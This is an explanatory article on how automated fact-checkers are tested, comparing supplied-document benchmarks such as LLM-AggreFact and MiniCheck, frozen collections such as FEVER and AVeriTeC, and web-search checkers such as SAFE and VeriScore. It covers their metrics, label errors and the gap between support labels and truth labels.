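# Testing automated fact-checkers with supplied documents and on the open web

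## Two tests for a fact-checker: evidence supplied and evidence to be found

An automated fact-checker is a program that takes a statement and returns a verdict on it, such as "supported", "false" or "not enough information". Researchers first proposed such programs to help journalists and content moderators check political claims and rumours. More recently, they have used them to check text written by large language models, because these models produce fluent answers that mix correct statements with invented ones. Fact-checkers can be wrong too, and researchers test them in two main ways. In one, they give the program a claim and a document and ask whether the document supports the claim. In the other, they give it only the claim, so it has to search for evidence before it can answer. Supplying a document is far easier than repeating a web search, so it matters in practice whether a good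 result on one kind of test predicts a good result on the other.

### Why long answers are split into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems for short biographies and paid people to check the results against Wikipedia. A biography from ChatGPT ran to about 155 words and held about 35 separate pieces of information. In 40% of ChatGPT's sentences, pieces that Wikipedia supported sat beside pieces that it did not. A single verdict on the whole answer, or even on one sentence, would lose most of this. Min and colleagues therefore broke each answer into atomic claims (they call them atomic facts): short statements, taken from a longer text, that a reader can check one at a time. The score of an answer $y$ is then the share of its atomic claims that a chosen knowledge source $C$ supports:

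$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{I}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where $A_y$ is the list of atomic claims in $y$. ChatGPT scored 58%. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, keeps the same two steps, splitting and then validating.

The second step is slow and expensive when people do it. Checking each biography cost $4, so checking the 6,500 biographies that Min and colleagues later scored, from 13 further models, would have cost $26,000. They instead used a language model with a search over Wikipedia, and report that its scores came within 2% of the human scores. That figure compares the overall scores given to each model, in which wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims can cancel out, so it does not measure how often the program was right about individual claims.

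Model developers now publish results that depend on automated fact-checkers. For part of the evaluation in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an earlier model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer. Other instances of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. For answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI used a grading model with web access and compared it with human raters, who agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans. If so, the 75% doesn't measure the grader's accuracy, and the evidence that the grader is good depends on OpenAI's own judgment of the disputed claims.

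Even a small error rate in a fact-checker matters because most claims in a modern model's answers are correct. Suppose 5 of every 100 claims are false, and the fact-checker gives the right verdict on 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. It will flag 4.5 false claims and 9.5 true ones per hundred. The reported error rate will be 14%, nearly three times the real one, and about two thirds of the flagged claims will be true. Researchers detect such faults through meta-evaluation, which tests an evaluator against labels they take to be correct.

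### The two tasks as functions

In a supplied-document test, the researcher provides a document $d$ and a claim $c$, and the program under test is a verifier, the component that reads a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict:

$$V(d, c) \in \{\text{supported}, \text{unsupported}\}$$

The correct answer is a support label, which records whether the document supports the claim, regardless of whether the claim is true. *MiniCheck* (2024) defines the task this way. It introduced a small, cheap verifier and LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten existing datasets. The verifier scores each pair of document and claim, and a score above 0.5 counts as "supported". "Unsupported" covers both a document that contradicts the claim and one that doesn't address it. *MiniCheck* merges the two because contradictions are rare in its data.

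When there are several documents, *MiniCheck* takes the highest score among them, so one supporting document is enough. This is sensible if every document is trustworthy. It is awkward on the web, because an extra page can only move the verdict towards "supported", however many pages contradict the claim.

An open-web test begins with the claim alone, and the correct answer is a truth label, which records whether the claim is correct in the world. The program under test is now a whole checker, meaning the verifier plus whatever finds and selects its evidence. It computes something like

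$$c \;\rightarrow\; \text{queries} \;\rightarrow\; \text{retrieved pages} \;\rightarrow\; \text{selected passages } E \;\rightarrow\; J(c, E)$$

where $J$ is the final verdict: true, false, or not enough information (NEI), which means that the available evidence does not decide the claim. A poor query can miss the decisive page. The search engine may return that page while the selection step drops the decisive paragraph, or the paragraph may arrive and the verifier misread it.

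The last arrow resembles the supplied-document task, but the verifier now receives fragments from several sources, some irrelevant and some conflicting. It also has to distinguish "false" from "not enough information", which the two-way support label does not separate.

### Frozen collections: FEVER and AVeriTeC

The fixed-store test falls between these two. The checker must search for evidence, but only in a frozen collection of documents. Every system has the same pages available, and another laboratory can repeat the experiment a year later. Two datasets supply most of the claims for these tests.

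The older test, *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), is built from Wikipedia. Annotators took sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages and wrote claims that each contained one fact. They then altered the claims, for instance by negating them, swapping one entity for another, or making them more general. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each of the 185,445 claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For "supported" and "refuted" claims, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. These human-recorded passages are the gold evidence, as distinct from the retrieved evidence that a checker's own search returns. About 17% of the claims need more than one sentence of evidence.

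FEVER's labelling guidelines strictly limit the use of outside knowledge. A sentence that describes Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships, so annotators should label the claim "not enough info". Thorne and colleagues also avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth considering. FEVER's labels are therefore support labels, judged against an encyclopedia instead of a single document.

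*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) comes closer to the work of journalists. It contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. One annotator rewrote each claim so that it could stand alone. A second broke the investigation into questions, answered them using a search tool limited to web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict. A third gave a verdict after seeing only these questions and answers. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and if they still differed, the claim was discarded. The four labels are supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". The last covers claims like "The USA has succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years", for which the recorded answers show a fall between 2007 and 2017 and then a rise of 3.4% in 2018.

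These are the closest thing the field has to truth labels at this scale, but they are still human judgments. Schlichtkrull and colleagues state that the labels relate only to the evidence their annotators found.

The frozen collection came a year later, with a public competition described in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The organisers archived an average of 955 documents for each claim. They searched Google with queries built from the claim and from the annotators' questions and answers. They also ran distractor queries with changed names and dates, and added the pages the annotators had cited. The collection was therefore built partly with knowledge of the answers, which a checker on the live web doesn't have. Entrants could also use a search engine, and three teams did, including Papelo, which came fifth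 of 21. The same claims can therefore be used to test checkers both with a fixed collection and on the open web.

Each store is supposed to contain the gold evidence, but Papelo found that for 297 of 500 development claims the organisers' software had failed to extract the text of at least one gold document correctly. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, searched the archived collections for the pages cited for 99 AVeriTeC claims and found all the cited pages for only 39 claims. They ran experiments on both small stores of annotated evidence and the full collections, and they do not treat either as equivalent to open web search.

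### One claim in three tests

Take the invented claim that the Lindmoor tunnel cost 90 million euros. Suppose that figure was the contractor's estimate, a newspaper printed it as the final cost when the tunnel opened, and the national audit office later put the cost at 140 million.

In a supplied-document test, the researcher gives the verifier the newspaper article, and the correct answer is "supported". A verifier that answered "unsupported" because it had learned the real figure in training would lose the point, and should, because the test measures how well it reads the document.

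The checker could instead be given a fixed store containing the article, a dozen pages that copied its figure, the audit report, and several hundred pages about other tunnels. To reach the correct answer, "false", it must retrieve the audit report, but a search on the words of the claim will favour pages that contain "90 million". Thorne and colleagues point out that claims often lack the information that would lead to the evidence refuting them. The checker must then prefer the audit office to the newspaper and the dozen copies. If the report is absent from the store, a checker that reads the remaining pages perfectly may still answer "supported", and the benchmark will count an error that no change to the verifier could have prevented.

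In the open-web test, the correct answer is again "false". The report is online, perhaps as a badly scanned PDF, but a search engine may not return it. The newspaper may also have corrected its article since the researchers recorded their label.

### Support and truth

The article can be paired with other claims about the tunnel, and four of them fill every combination of the two labels.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
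|---|---|---|
| The article supports the claim | "The tunnel opened in 2019." | "The tunnel cost 90 million euros." |
| The article does not support the claim | "The tunnel is four kilometres long." (The article gives no length.) | "The tunnel is the longest in the country." (The article makes no comparison, and a longer tunnel exists.) |

For the opening date and for the record length, the support label and the truth label point the same way. For the cost and for the four kilometres they do not. If someone reads "supported" as "true" and "unsupported" as "false", then even a flawless verifier is right only as often as claims fall into the two agreeing cells:

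$$\text{accuracy on truth} = P(\text{supported, true}) + P(\text{unsupported, false})$$

When 10% of claims are falsehoods that the documents repeat and 15% are truths that the documents don't mention, the ceiling on accuracy is 75%. Improving the documents raises that ceiling, but training a better verifier does not.

Min and colleagues designed around this by defining factual precision relative to a source that users trust. They assume that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim and that the source does not conflict with itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there, but both problem cases still appear in their data. PerplexityAI, a search-based system, wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for a debut director. A sentence in Wikipedia contained the same claim, but a table there listed only one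 award. The table was correct, and the annotators marked the claim as not supported. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities. His Wikipedia page does not mention this, so the annotators marked that claim as not supported too, although it may well be true.

### Counting correct verdicts

Accuracy, the share of claims given the right verdict, is misleading when one label dominates. Journalists mostly investigate claims they suspect are false, so 62% of the claims in AVeriTeC's original test set are labeled "refuted". A program that always answered "refuted" would score 62%.

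There are two common remedies. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the shares of each class that the program labels correctly. *MiniCheck* uses it for the two classes of the support label. If a test contains $S$ supported and $U$ unsupported claims, and the verifier accepts $s$ of the supported ones and rejects $u$ of the unsupported ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{s/S + u/U}{2}$$ Macro-F1 starts from the F1 score of each class, the harmonic mean of precision (how many of the verdicts "false" are right) and recall (how many of the false claims get that verdict), and averages these scores with equal weights.

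Suppose that out of 100 claims, 80 are false and 20 are true. One program always answers "false". Another correctly labels 60 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 80% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Right on 60 of 80 false and 15 of 20 true | 75% | 75% | 0.69 |

Always answering "false" gives a recall of 100% on false claims and 0% on true ones, so the balanced accuracy is 50%. The F1 is 0.89 for "false" and 0 for "true", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.44. Plain accuracy ranks this useless program ahead. Balanced accuracy also has an advantage over macro-F1 when comparing results across datasets, because it doesn't change with the mix of true and false claims if the program's recall on each class stays the same. Macro-F1 does change, because precision depends on the mix.

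Accuracy can mislead when one label dominates. Pavlíček and colleagues report 65.0% accuracy for one configuration of their checker on 100 AVeriTeC claims, where always answering "refuted" would score 66%. But the checker's balanced accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 25% for the constant answer over four classes, so it distinguished between the classes much better than its plain accuracy suggests. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scores 53.2% on AVeriTeC's development claims when given no evidence. This kind of claim-only baseline is meant to reveal memorised answers and shortcuts, but 61% of these claims are refuted, and without figures for each class, readers can't tell how much of the score reflects prior knowledge. FEVER avoids this problem by using equal numbers of each label in its development and test sets.

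### What a supplied-document score would have to predict

A score on supplied documents could predict performance on the open web in a strong or a weak sense. In the strong sense, accuracy stays about the same, so a verifier with 85% balanced accuracy on supplied documents would give a checker that is right about as often on the web. That is doubtful, because part of the loss in accuracy comes from the documents and part from the search. In the weak sense, only the ranking carries over. If verifier A beats verifier B on supplied documents, a checker built around A also beats one built around B when both use the same search. Somebody choosing a verifier needs only the ranking, which could hold even if every score dropped by twenty points. But the ranking could also change, for instance if the verifier that is best at recognising a clear statement in a document is also the most likely to accept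 a clear statement that is false.

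## Benchmarks that supply the document

A ranking of verifiers can carry over to the web only if it is sound. The usual ranking comes from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark released with the MiniCheck verifier in 2024 that now has a public leaderboard. It combines ten quite different datasets into one yes-or-no task, and leaves out some things that matter for web checking. Researchers later found that a fair number of the human labels in such datasets were wrong.

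### How LLM-AggreFact came together

In each of the ten datasets, people had already judged whether a document supports a piece of text. Four hold summaries of news articles, interviews and council meetings, each paired with the text it summarises. WiCE pairs sentences from Wikipedia with the web pages they cite, and is the only dataset with human-written claims. LFQA contains language models' answers to everyday questions, paired with documents that people or models retrieved or the researchers drew at random. The other four, Factcheck-GPT, ClaimVerify, ExpertQA and REVEAL, began with a search for evidence. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the page that announced LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard, added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, which covers models that answer from retrieved documents.

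Every item became a record with four fields, which the MiniCheck code page lists as the dataset's name, the document, the claim and the label (1 for "supported" and 0 otherwise). Three of the sources already used two labels. The rest used three or four, so the team counted the top grade as "supported" and all the others as "unsupported".

The negative class therefore includes partly supported claims as well as contradicted and unaddressed ones. If an article says the Lindmoor tunnel opened in 2019 but doesn't give its length, "The tunnel opened in 2019 and is four kilometres long" and "The tunnel opened in 2017" both get the label 0.

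The team also rejected HaluEval and SummEdits because models had been told to make the errors in them, and such errors differ from the ones models make unprompted. It rejected the biographies from *FActScore* because the annotators could have consulted Wikipedia articles other than the ones a program retrieves. As a result, a noticeable share of the labels looked wrong when the claim was compared with a particular passage, even if they were right for Wikipedia as a whole.

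The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy on each dataset and takes the plain average of the eleven, although the datasets differ enormously in size. Of the 29,320 test claims, 16,371 come from RAGTruth. AggreFact-CNN, which holds summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, has 558, of which only 57 are unsupported. One more correct verdict on one of those 57 claims raises the overall score by

$$\frac{1}{11} \cdot \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{57} \approx 0.0008,$$

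or 0.08 percentage points. An unsupported claim in RAGTruth counts for about a twentieth of that.

### What the frozen search results leave out

The four components that began with a search come closest to what a web checker does. *MiniCheck* describes their original form as follows.

| Component | Claims | Evidence | Original labels | Test claims (unsupported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factcheck-GPT | Atomic claims from model answers | Passages retrieved for each claim | Completely support, partially support, refute, irrelevant | 1,566 (76%) |
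| ClaimVerify | Sentences from four generative search engines | Pages the engines cited | Fully supported or not | 1,088 (27%) |
| ExpertQA | Sentences from six systems answering experts' questions | Cited or retrieved documents, joined together | Complete, partial, incomplete | 3,702 (20%) |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | Wikipedia paragraphs | Fully attributable, partially attributable, contradictory | 1,710 (77%) |

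The four-field record omits the search query, the other search results, and the page's address and date. Unless the passage itself indicates its source and date, a verifier can't determine whether the text comes from a ministry or a forum, or whether the page predates the event in the claim.

LLM-AggreFact also changes the meaning of a failed search. In Factcheck-GPT, "irrelevant" meant that the retrieved passage had nothing to do with the claim. A fact-checker who got such a passage would search again, but in LLM-AggreFact the item counts as "unsupported", and the verifier is marked correct for giving that label without searching further. The same label covers passages that refute a claim, which a web checker most needs to recognise.

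The team dropped the ExpertQA answers that a model wrote from memory without citing anything, because a sentence with no document cannot form a triple. They also left out the claims and evidence that people had edited by hand. In ClaimVerify, the search engine chose pages to support its own sentence, so pages that contradict the sentence were presumably seldom included.

### MiniCheck and its synthetic errors

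A good verifier needs many examples of subtle errors, and human annotation of real ones is expensive, so MiniCheck uses GPT-4 to generate them. In one of its two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a claim from Wikipedia into atomic claims. For each atomic claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "The tunnel opened in 2019", these could be "Workers finished the tunnel in October 2018" and "The first cars drove through five months after the work ended". GPT-4 then writes a passage that includes all the sentences and therefore supports the claim. To get a negative example, it writes a new passage with one sentence missing. The team found that 53% of these new passages still supported the claim and discarded them.

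The other method starts from real news articles. GPT-4 summarises a section of an article, and the team deletes the section's sentences one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 checks again which parts of the summary the remaining text supports. In both methods, the document lacks information needed to support the claim. This works for a benchmark that gives missing support and contradiction the same label, but it does little to train a model to tell the two apart.

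The team made 14,000 examples this way and added 21,000 from ANLI, a dataset about whether one text follows from another. The best MiniCheck model trained on them had 770 million parameters, very small for the time. In 2024 it averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on the ten datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4 and 70.4% for AlignScore, the best earlier specialised verifier. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost 24 cents with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4. Without the synthetic examples, MiniCheck's average dropped to 59.9%. Three of the researchers checked 80 of the synthetic labels by hand and found that about a fifth were wrong.

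### The leaderboard in late 2026

Bespoke Labs later trained a larger MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters, which led the leaderboard when it opened but has since dropped out of the top six. Most of the best published scores now come from "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reproduces the standings as of 15 November 2026 and adds its own system, which combines the answers of three commercial models by a fixed rule. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with GPT-4's 2024 result for comparison.

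| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (Genstrata) | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max (Bespoke Labs) | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef (Cloudflare) | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 (Perplexity) | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 (TypeSafe) | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| d1-ultra (Liquid AI) | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4 in 2024 (ten datasets) | 75.3 | 66.7 | 59.2 |

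Progress has been slow, even though language models improved greatly at other tasks over the same period. On the original ten datasets, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, three points above GPT-4. Scores on ExpertQA have barely changed, and the leading systems are only ten points better than random guessing. Either the task is extraordinarily hard or something is wrong with the test items.

The order at the top of the table means very little. GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 79.51 to 79.45, a gap smaller than the effect of a single unsupported CNN claim on the score. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, give their score a 95% interval of about two points and call the two systems indistinguishable. GauntletScore's rank also depends heavily on AggreFact-CNN. On the average of the other ten datasets, it falls behind nimble-v4-max, Clef and Decider and is roughly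 level with Jev and d1-ultra.

Systems with similar balanced accuracy can make quite different mistakes. One of the three models inside GauntletScore, used alone, accepts 89% of supported claims and catches 67% of unsupported ones. The combined system accepts 82% and catches 77%. Their balanced accuracy differs by less than two points, but the ten-point difference in unsupported claims caught matters a great deal to someone looking for invented claims. Hobbs and Hinson also tried a general-purpose frontier model alone on about a tenth of the claims. It scored 79.6% and the full system 80.0%, a difference well within the noise.

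All these systems may have been trained on the test labels, which are public. A related concern applies to *ThinknCheck*, in which Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. It scored 78.1%, against 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. But they trained it on LLM-AggreFact's development split, which for several components is the other half of the same dataset. The model could therefore learn how each group of annotators decided whether a claim was supported, an advantage MiniCheck did not have.

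Scores from different papers are not always consistent either. *InFi-Check* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 72.9% for MiniCheck on ExpertQA. With a fifth of the claims unsupported, a balanced accuracy of about 60% would limit macro-F1 to the low sixties, so the items or the labels must have differed.

### Wrong and doubtful labels

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied how much bad labels distort these comparisons. They took items from 14 benchmarks: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia pages) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material). After filtering, they had 1,749 examples with equal numbers of each label.

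Reading every example carefully would have taken too long, so the researchers used language models to find the suspicious ones. Four large models each gave a verdict and a rationale for every example. For 40% of the examples, at least one verdict differed from the human label. A smaller model was then given three prompts to check whether the dissenting rationale covered the whole claim, led logically to its verdict, and took only justified steps. The 344 examples that passed all three checks went to human review.

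Two of the researchers read each one, spending about four minutes on each. They counted a label as wrong only if both agreed with the model's reasoning and neither found it debatable. By this standard, 117 of the 1,749 examples (6.7%) were mislabelled and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. The model was clearly wrong in only 68 cases.

Many of the ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may fill in. One document refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. A reader who doesn't know football may reject the claim, though one who does will accept it. Other cases involve a vague phrase, a document that gives only part of a name, or a rounded number. The reviewers initially agreed on just 52% of the examples and had to recheck many of them.

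Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 labels and removed the 159 ambiguous examples. They call the remaining 1,590 examples ClearFacts and the removed ones GrayFacts. The table shows macro-F1 for six of the nine verifiers they ranked.

| Verifier | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
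| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 |

MiniCheck drops from second to fifth. It falls well behind o1, but with 1,590 examples each score has a margin of error of about two points either way, so its rank relative to the two R1 models is less certain.

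The method of correction may also have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage. Reviewers checked a label only if at least one of the four large general models had disagreed with it. Wrong labels that all four models shared were therefore left uncorrected, and each correction moved the label towards at least one model's answer. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them. The reviewers also saw the model's rationale, which could have swayed them. Still, a label changed only if two people found the reasoning beyond dispute, so it's unlikely that most of the 117 corrections were mistaken.

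The GrayFacts scores need more careful interpretation. o1 gets a macro-F1 of 9.4%, while random guessing would get about 50%. Seo and colleagues suspect that the source datasets treat borderline cases differently. Selection must also play a part, because an example could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of four strong models had already contradicted its label. Models that resemble those four are bound to do badly. MiniCheck's score of 30.9% shows only that it agrees with the original annotators more often, not that it handles ambiguity better.

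Bad labels are unevenly spread. Of the 47 AggreFact-CNN claims in the sample that the original annotators had marked as not supported, at most 21 kept that label in ClearFacts. If the 57 unsupported CNN claims on the leaderboard are similar, GauntletScore's largest advantage comes from the component with some of the least trustworthy labels. On the cleaned ExpertQA examples in ClearFacts, o1 reaches 83.8% macro-F1, so the leaderboard scores near 60% probably reflect the items more than the models' reading ability.

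Seo and colleagues also found that general models do better when the prompt includes a few solved examples. Nine examples raised GPT-4o's score from 83.3% to 87.3%, and o1 scored highest, at 88.7%. The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard uses no such examples, so it may understate how well general models can do.

MiniCheck was weakest on claims that need several steps of reasoning. On SciFact it scored 89.8%, close to the 93.2% o1 reached with solved examples. On CoverBench it scored 59% or 60%, depending on which of two tables in the paper one uses, against 75% or 79% for o1. On HoVer it trailed o1 by about ten points. Training can narrow this gap. Seo and colleagues trained a model called ClearCheck on 25,200 synthetic claims, each assembled from linked facts in several Wikipedia articles. It scored 7.5 points higher on CoverBench and 5.4 points higher on HoVer than the same model trained on ANLI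 alone.

The SciFact result is hard to reconcile with *ThinknCheck*, where Rao and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of exactly 50.0% for MiniCheck on SciFact, the same score a program would get by always giving the same verdict. Their own model without rationales scored 21.7%, and reversing all its verdicts would have given 78.3%. These scores suggest a problem in the test set-up, such as unreadable answers being counted as errors, so they are weak evidence that rationales help a verifier on unfamiliar material.

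### The claims that never reached the test

Seo and colleagues selected the 1,749 examples before any of this work on labels. They had a language model judge whether anyone could verify each claim, without showing it the document, and removed about 42% of the items as ambiguous or unverifiable. One was "This is not considered overpopulation", which doesn't specify what "this" is, and others expressed an opinion. The researchers removed another 3% because the claim copied the document almost word for word.

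They later ran the filter on 100 items from each dataset to see which lost the most. It discarded 85 of the RAGTruth claims, 68 from LFQA, 63 from ExpertQA and only 6 from REVEAL. The filter was deliberately strict and will have thrown out some sound claims, so these figures don't measure how many are really unverifiable. Seo and colleagues warn that the 6.7% and 9.1% don't describe the original datasets either.

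This filtering makes sense for a study of label errors, but a deployed checker has to handle whatever sentences a model has written, and many of those begin with "this" or "the company". An experiment in *MiniCheck* shows that supplying the document hides this difficulty. GPT-4 rewrote the claims in seven of the datasets so that they could stand alone, which changed 57% of them in LFQA and 47% in ExpertQA. Accuracy hardly changed, with GPT-4 staying at 75.3% and MiniCheck losing 0.6 points. A verifier with the right document can usually infer what "this" means, but a web checker has to work that out before it can write a query.

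### What the document settles in advance

Supplied-document tests are good at isolating how well a verifier reads. Every verifier gets the same claim and text, so a wrong verdict means that the verifier misread the text or that the label is wrong, and a person can often find out which within minutes. The tests can also reveal small effects, such as the contribution of MiniCheck's synthetic data, that changing search results could easily have obscured. They are cheap enough to run on tens of thousands of claims, and they can be repeated. Hobbs and Hinson identified the exact version of the test file, ran every claim once, and published all 29,320 verdicts for others to score.

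This control comes from fixing three properties of the evidence that a web checker has to establish for itself.

- Relevance. Somebody has already chosen the document. Some documents in LFQA and Factcheck-GPT have little to do with the claim, but the verifier only has to answer "unsupported". It never has to find a better one.
- Sufficiency. The document is all there is, so "unsupported" ends the matter. On the web, a checker that finds nothing must decide whether to try another query or to answer "not enough information", and stopping too early is a common way to be wrong.
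- Reliability. The verifier has to take the document as true, even when it is the newspaper with the wrong cost for the tunnel.

Supplying the document can leave much of a working fact-checker untested. GauntletScore, for example, normally searches the web and public records and gives some sources more weight than others. Hobbs and Hinson switched off all of these features for LLM-AggreFact, and they state that their results don't cover them.

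## Checkers that search the web and their comparison with human labels

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a well-known checker that finds its own evidence. It uses Google Search to score long answers. Its developers compared it with human labels and concluded that it could outperform the human labelers. Later checkers keep some of its steps and drop or merge others.

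### From a long answer to a verdict

Suppose a model writes of the Lindmoor tunnel, "It opened in 2019 and cost 90 million euros." SAFE prompts a language model to split the sentence into atomic claims, such as "It cost 90 million euros." That claim is useless as a search query because it doesn't name the tunnel, so another prompt rewrites each claim to stand alone, as in "The Lindmoor tunnel cost 90 million euros." SAFE then prompts the model to judge whether each claim is relevant enough to check, and discards it if not.

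For each remaining claim, SAFE runs five Google searches by default, each with a query written by the model. It keeps only the snippets from the top three results of each search, which are the line or two of text that Google prints under a link, so the verifier works from at most 15 snippets. The verifier decides whether they support the claim, and it puts a claim that none of them mentions in the same class as a false one.

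Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested SAFE on biographies with about 44 claims each, which requires about 220 searches per biography at five queries per claim. They report that checking each response costs 49 cents and takes nearly 29 minutes when the steps run one after another.

Five searches do not always find more than one would. For the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays, several of SAFE's searches returned the same sentence about his date of birth. Some snippets included Google's note "Missing: career plays", which only means that a page lacks those search words. SAFE marked the claim as unsupported, although Gasalla's Wikipedia article has several paragraphs on his work in the theatre.

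### What later checkers changed

The splitting step also causes problems, because SAFE breaks up everything in an answer, including sentences that nobody could check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives examples from SAFE's output such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". From one sentence about Napoleon's house on St Helena, SAFE produced four overlapping claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A single mistake about the house could therefore count several times in the score.

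Song and colleagues' own checker, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction prompt includes each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so the model can fill in what words like "it" refer to during extraction, without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore also drops the relevance filter and uses the claim itself as the search query, retrieving up to ten results.

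Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons (93%). But to save time and money, Song and colleagues ran SAFE without its relevance filter, which is meant to remove pointless claims. They argue that the filter also removes good claims, but the result still compares VeriScore with a reduced version of SAFE.

Three annotators then judged 320 of VeriScore's claims against the search results that Google had returned for them.

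| Human verdict, given the search results | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 176 (55%) |
| Contradicted | 9 (3%) |
| Some part neither supported nor contradicted | 128 (40%) |
| Some part both supported and contradicted | 7 (2%) |

VeriScore merges the last three rows into "unsupported". The search results left 14 claims unsettled for every one they contradicted, so the share of unsupported claims is a very poor estimate of how often the model was wrong. These are again support labels, but judged against a handful of snippets instead of a document. The annotators agreed well (all three gave the same verdict on 82% of the claims they shared), but their labels can only test how well a verifier reads the snippets, not whether a better search would have settled the claim.

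VeriScore still needs about 60 calls to models and to Google for a typical response: 14 to extract claims, 23 to search and 23 to verify. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFASTSCORE*, replaced the model calls with a single one. They use each sentence of the response as a search query, pool the snippets (about 186), and give them, along with the response, to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on VeriScore's output. The model lists the verifiable claims and labels each one. The whole process runs 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore.

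The fast model's scores for whole responses correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but the two agree less closely on individual claims. The fast model reproduced 66% of VeriScore's claims with the same label and 17.6% with the opposite label, and it missed another 15%. On the claims that both systems listed, they therefore disagreed about one time in five. VeriScore is itself an automatic checker, and if it wrongly rejects true claims that its snippets don't mention, a faster model that learned from it will be rewarded for doing the same.

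FIRE changes the search itself. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, let the model choose at every step between answering and searching again:

$$f(c, E, k) = \begin{cases} \text{final answer} & \text{if confident} \\ \text{next search query} & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $E$ is the evidence gathered so far, which starts out empty, and $k$ is what the model learned in training. New snippets go into $E$, and after a fixed number of searches the model has to answer. FIRE also stops early when consecutive queries or results become nearly identical. Compared with the other checkers that Xie and colleagues tried, FIRE cut the cost of the language model by an average factor of 7.6 and the cost of searching by 16.5.

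Much of the saving comes from not searching. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims from what it had learned in training. This is sensible for a claim like "Paris is the capital of France", but riskier when the model under test and the checker's model learned the same mistake from the same web pages, because the checker may then mark the false claim as true without looking it up.

### SAFE's 72% agreement with human labels

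SAFE agreed with human ratings on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. Its developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and found that SAFE was right in 76. On this basis they described its performance as "superhuman".

The human labels came from *FActScore*, whose annotators had judged biographies against the English Wikipedia, whereas SAFE searched Google. If a claim is true but Wikipedia doesn't mention it, a FActScore annotator should label it "not supported" and SAFE should label it "supported". Re-examining the disagreement by checking whether the claim is true will count it as a human error, even though the annotator did the task correctly.

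Some algebra shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are only two labels, and let $\delta$ be the share of claims for which the correct Wikipedia-based label differs from the truth. Let $h$ be how often the annotators made a mistake about the question they had been asked. Their label then differs from the truth in a share

$$q = \delta(1-h) + (1-\delta)h$$

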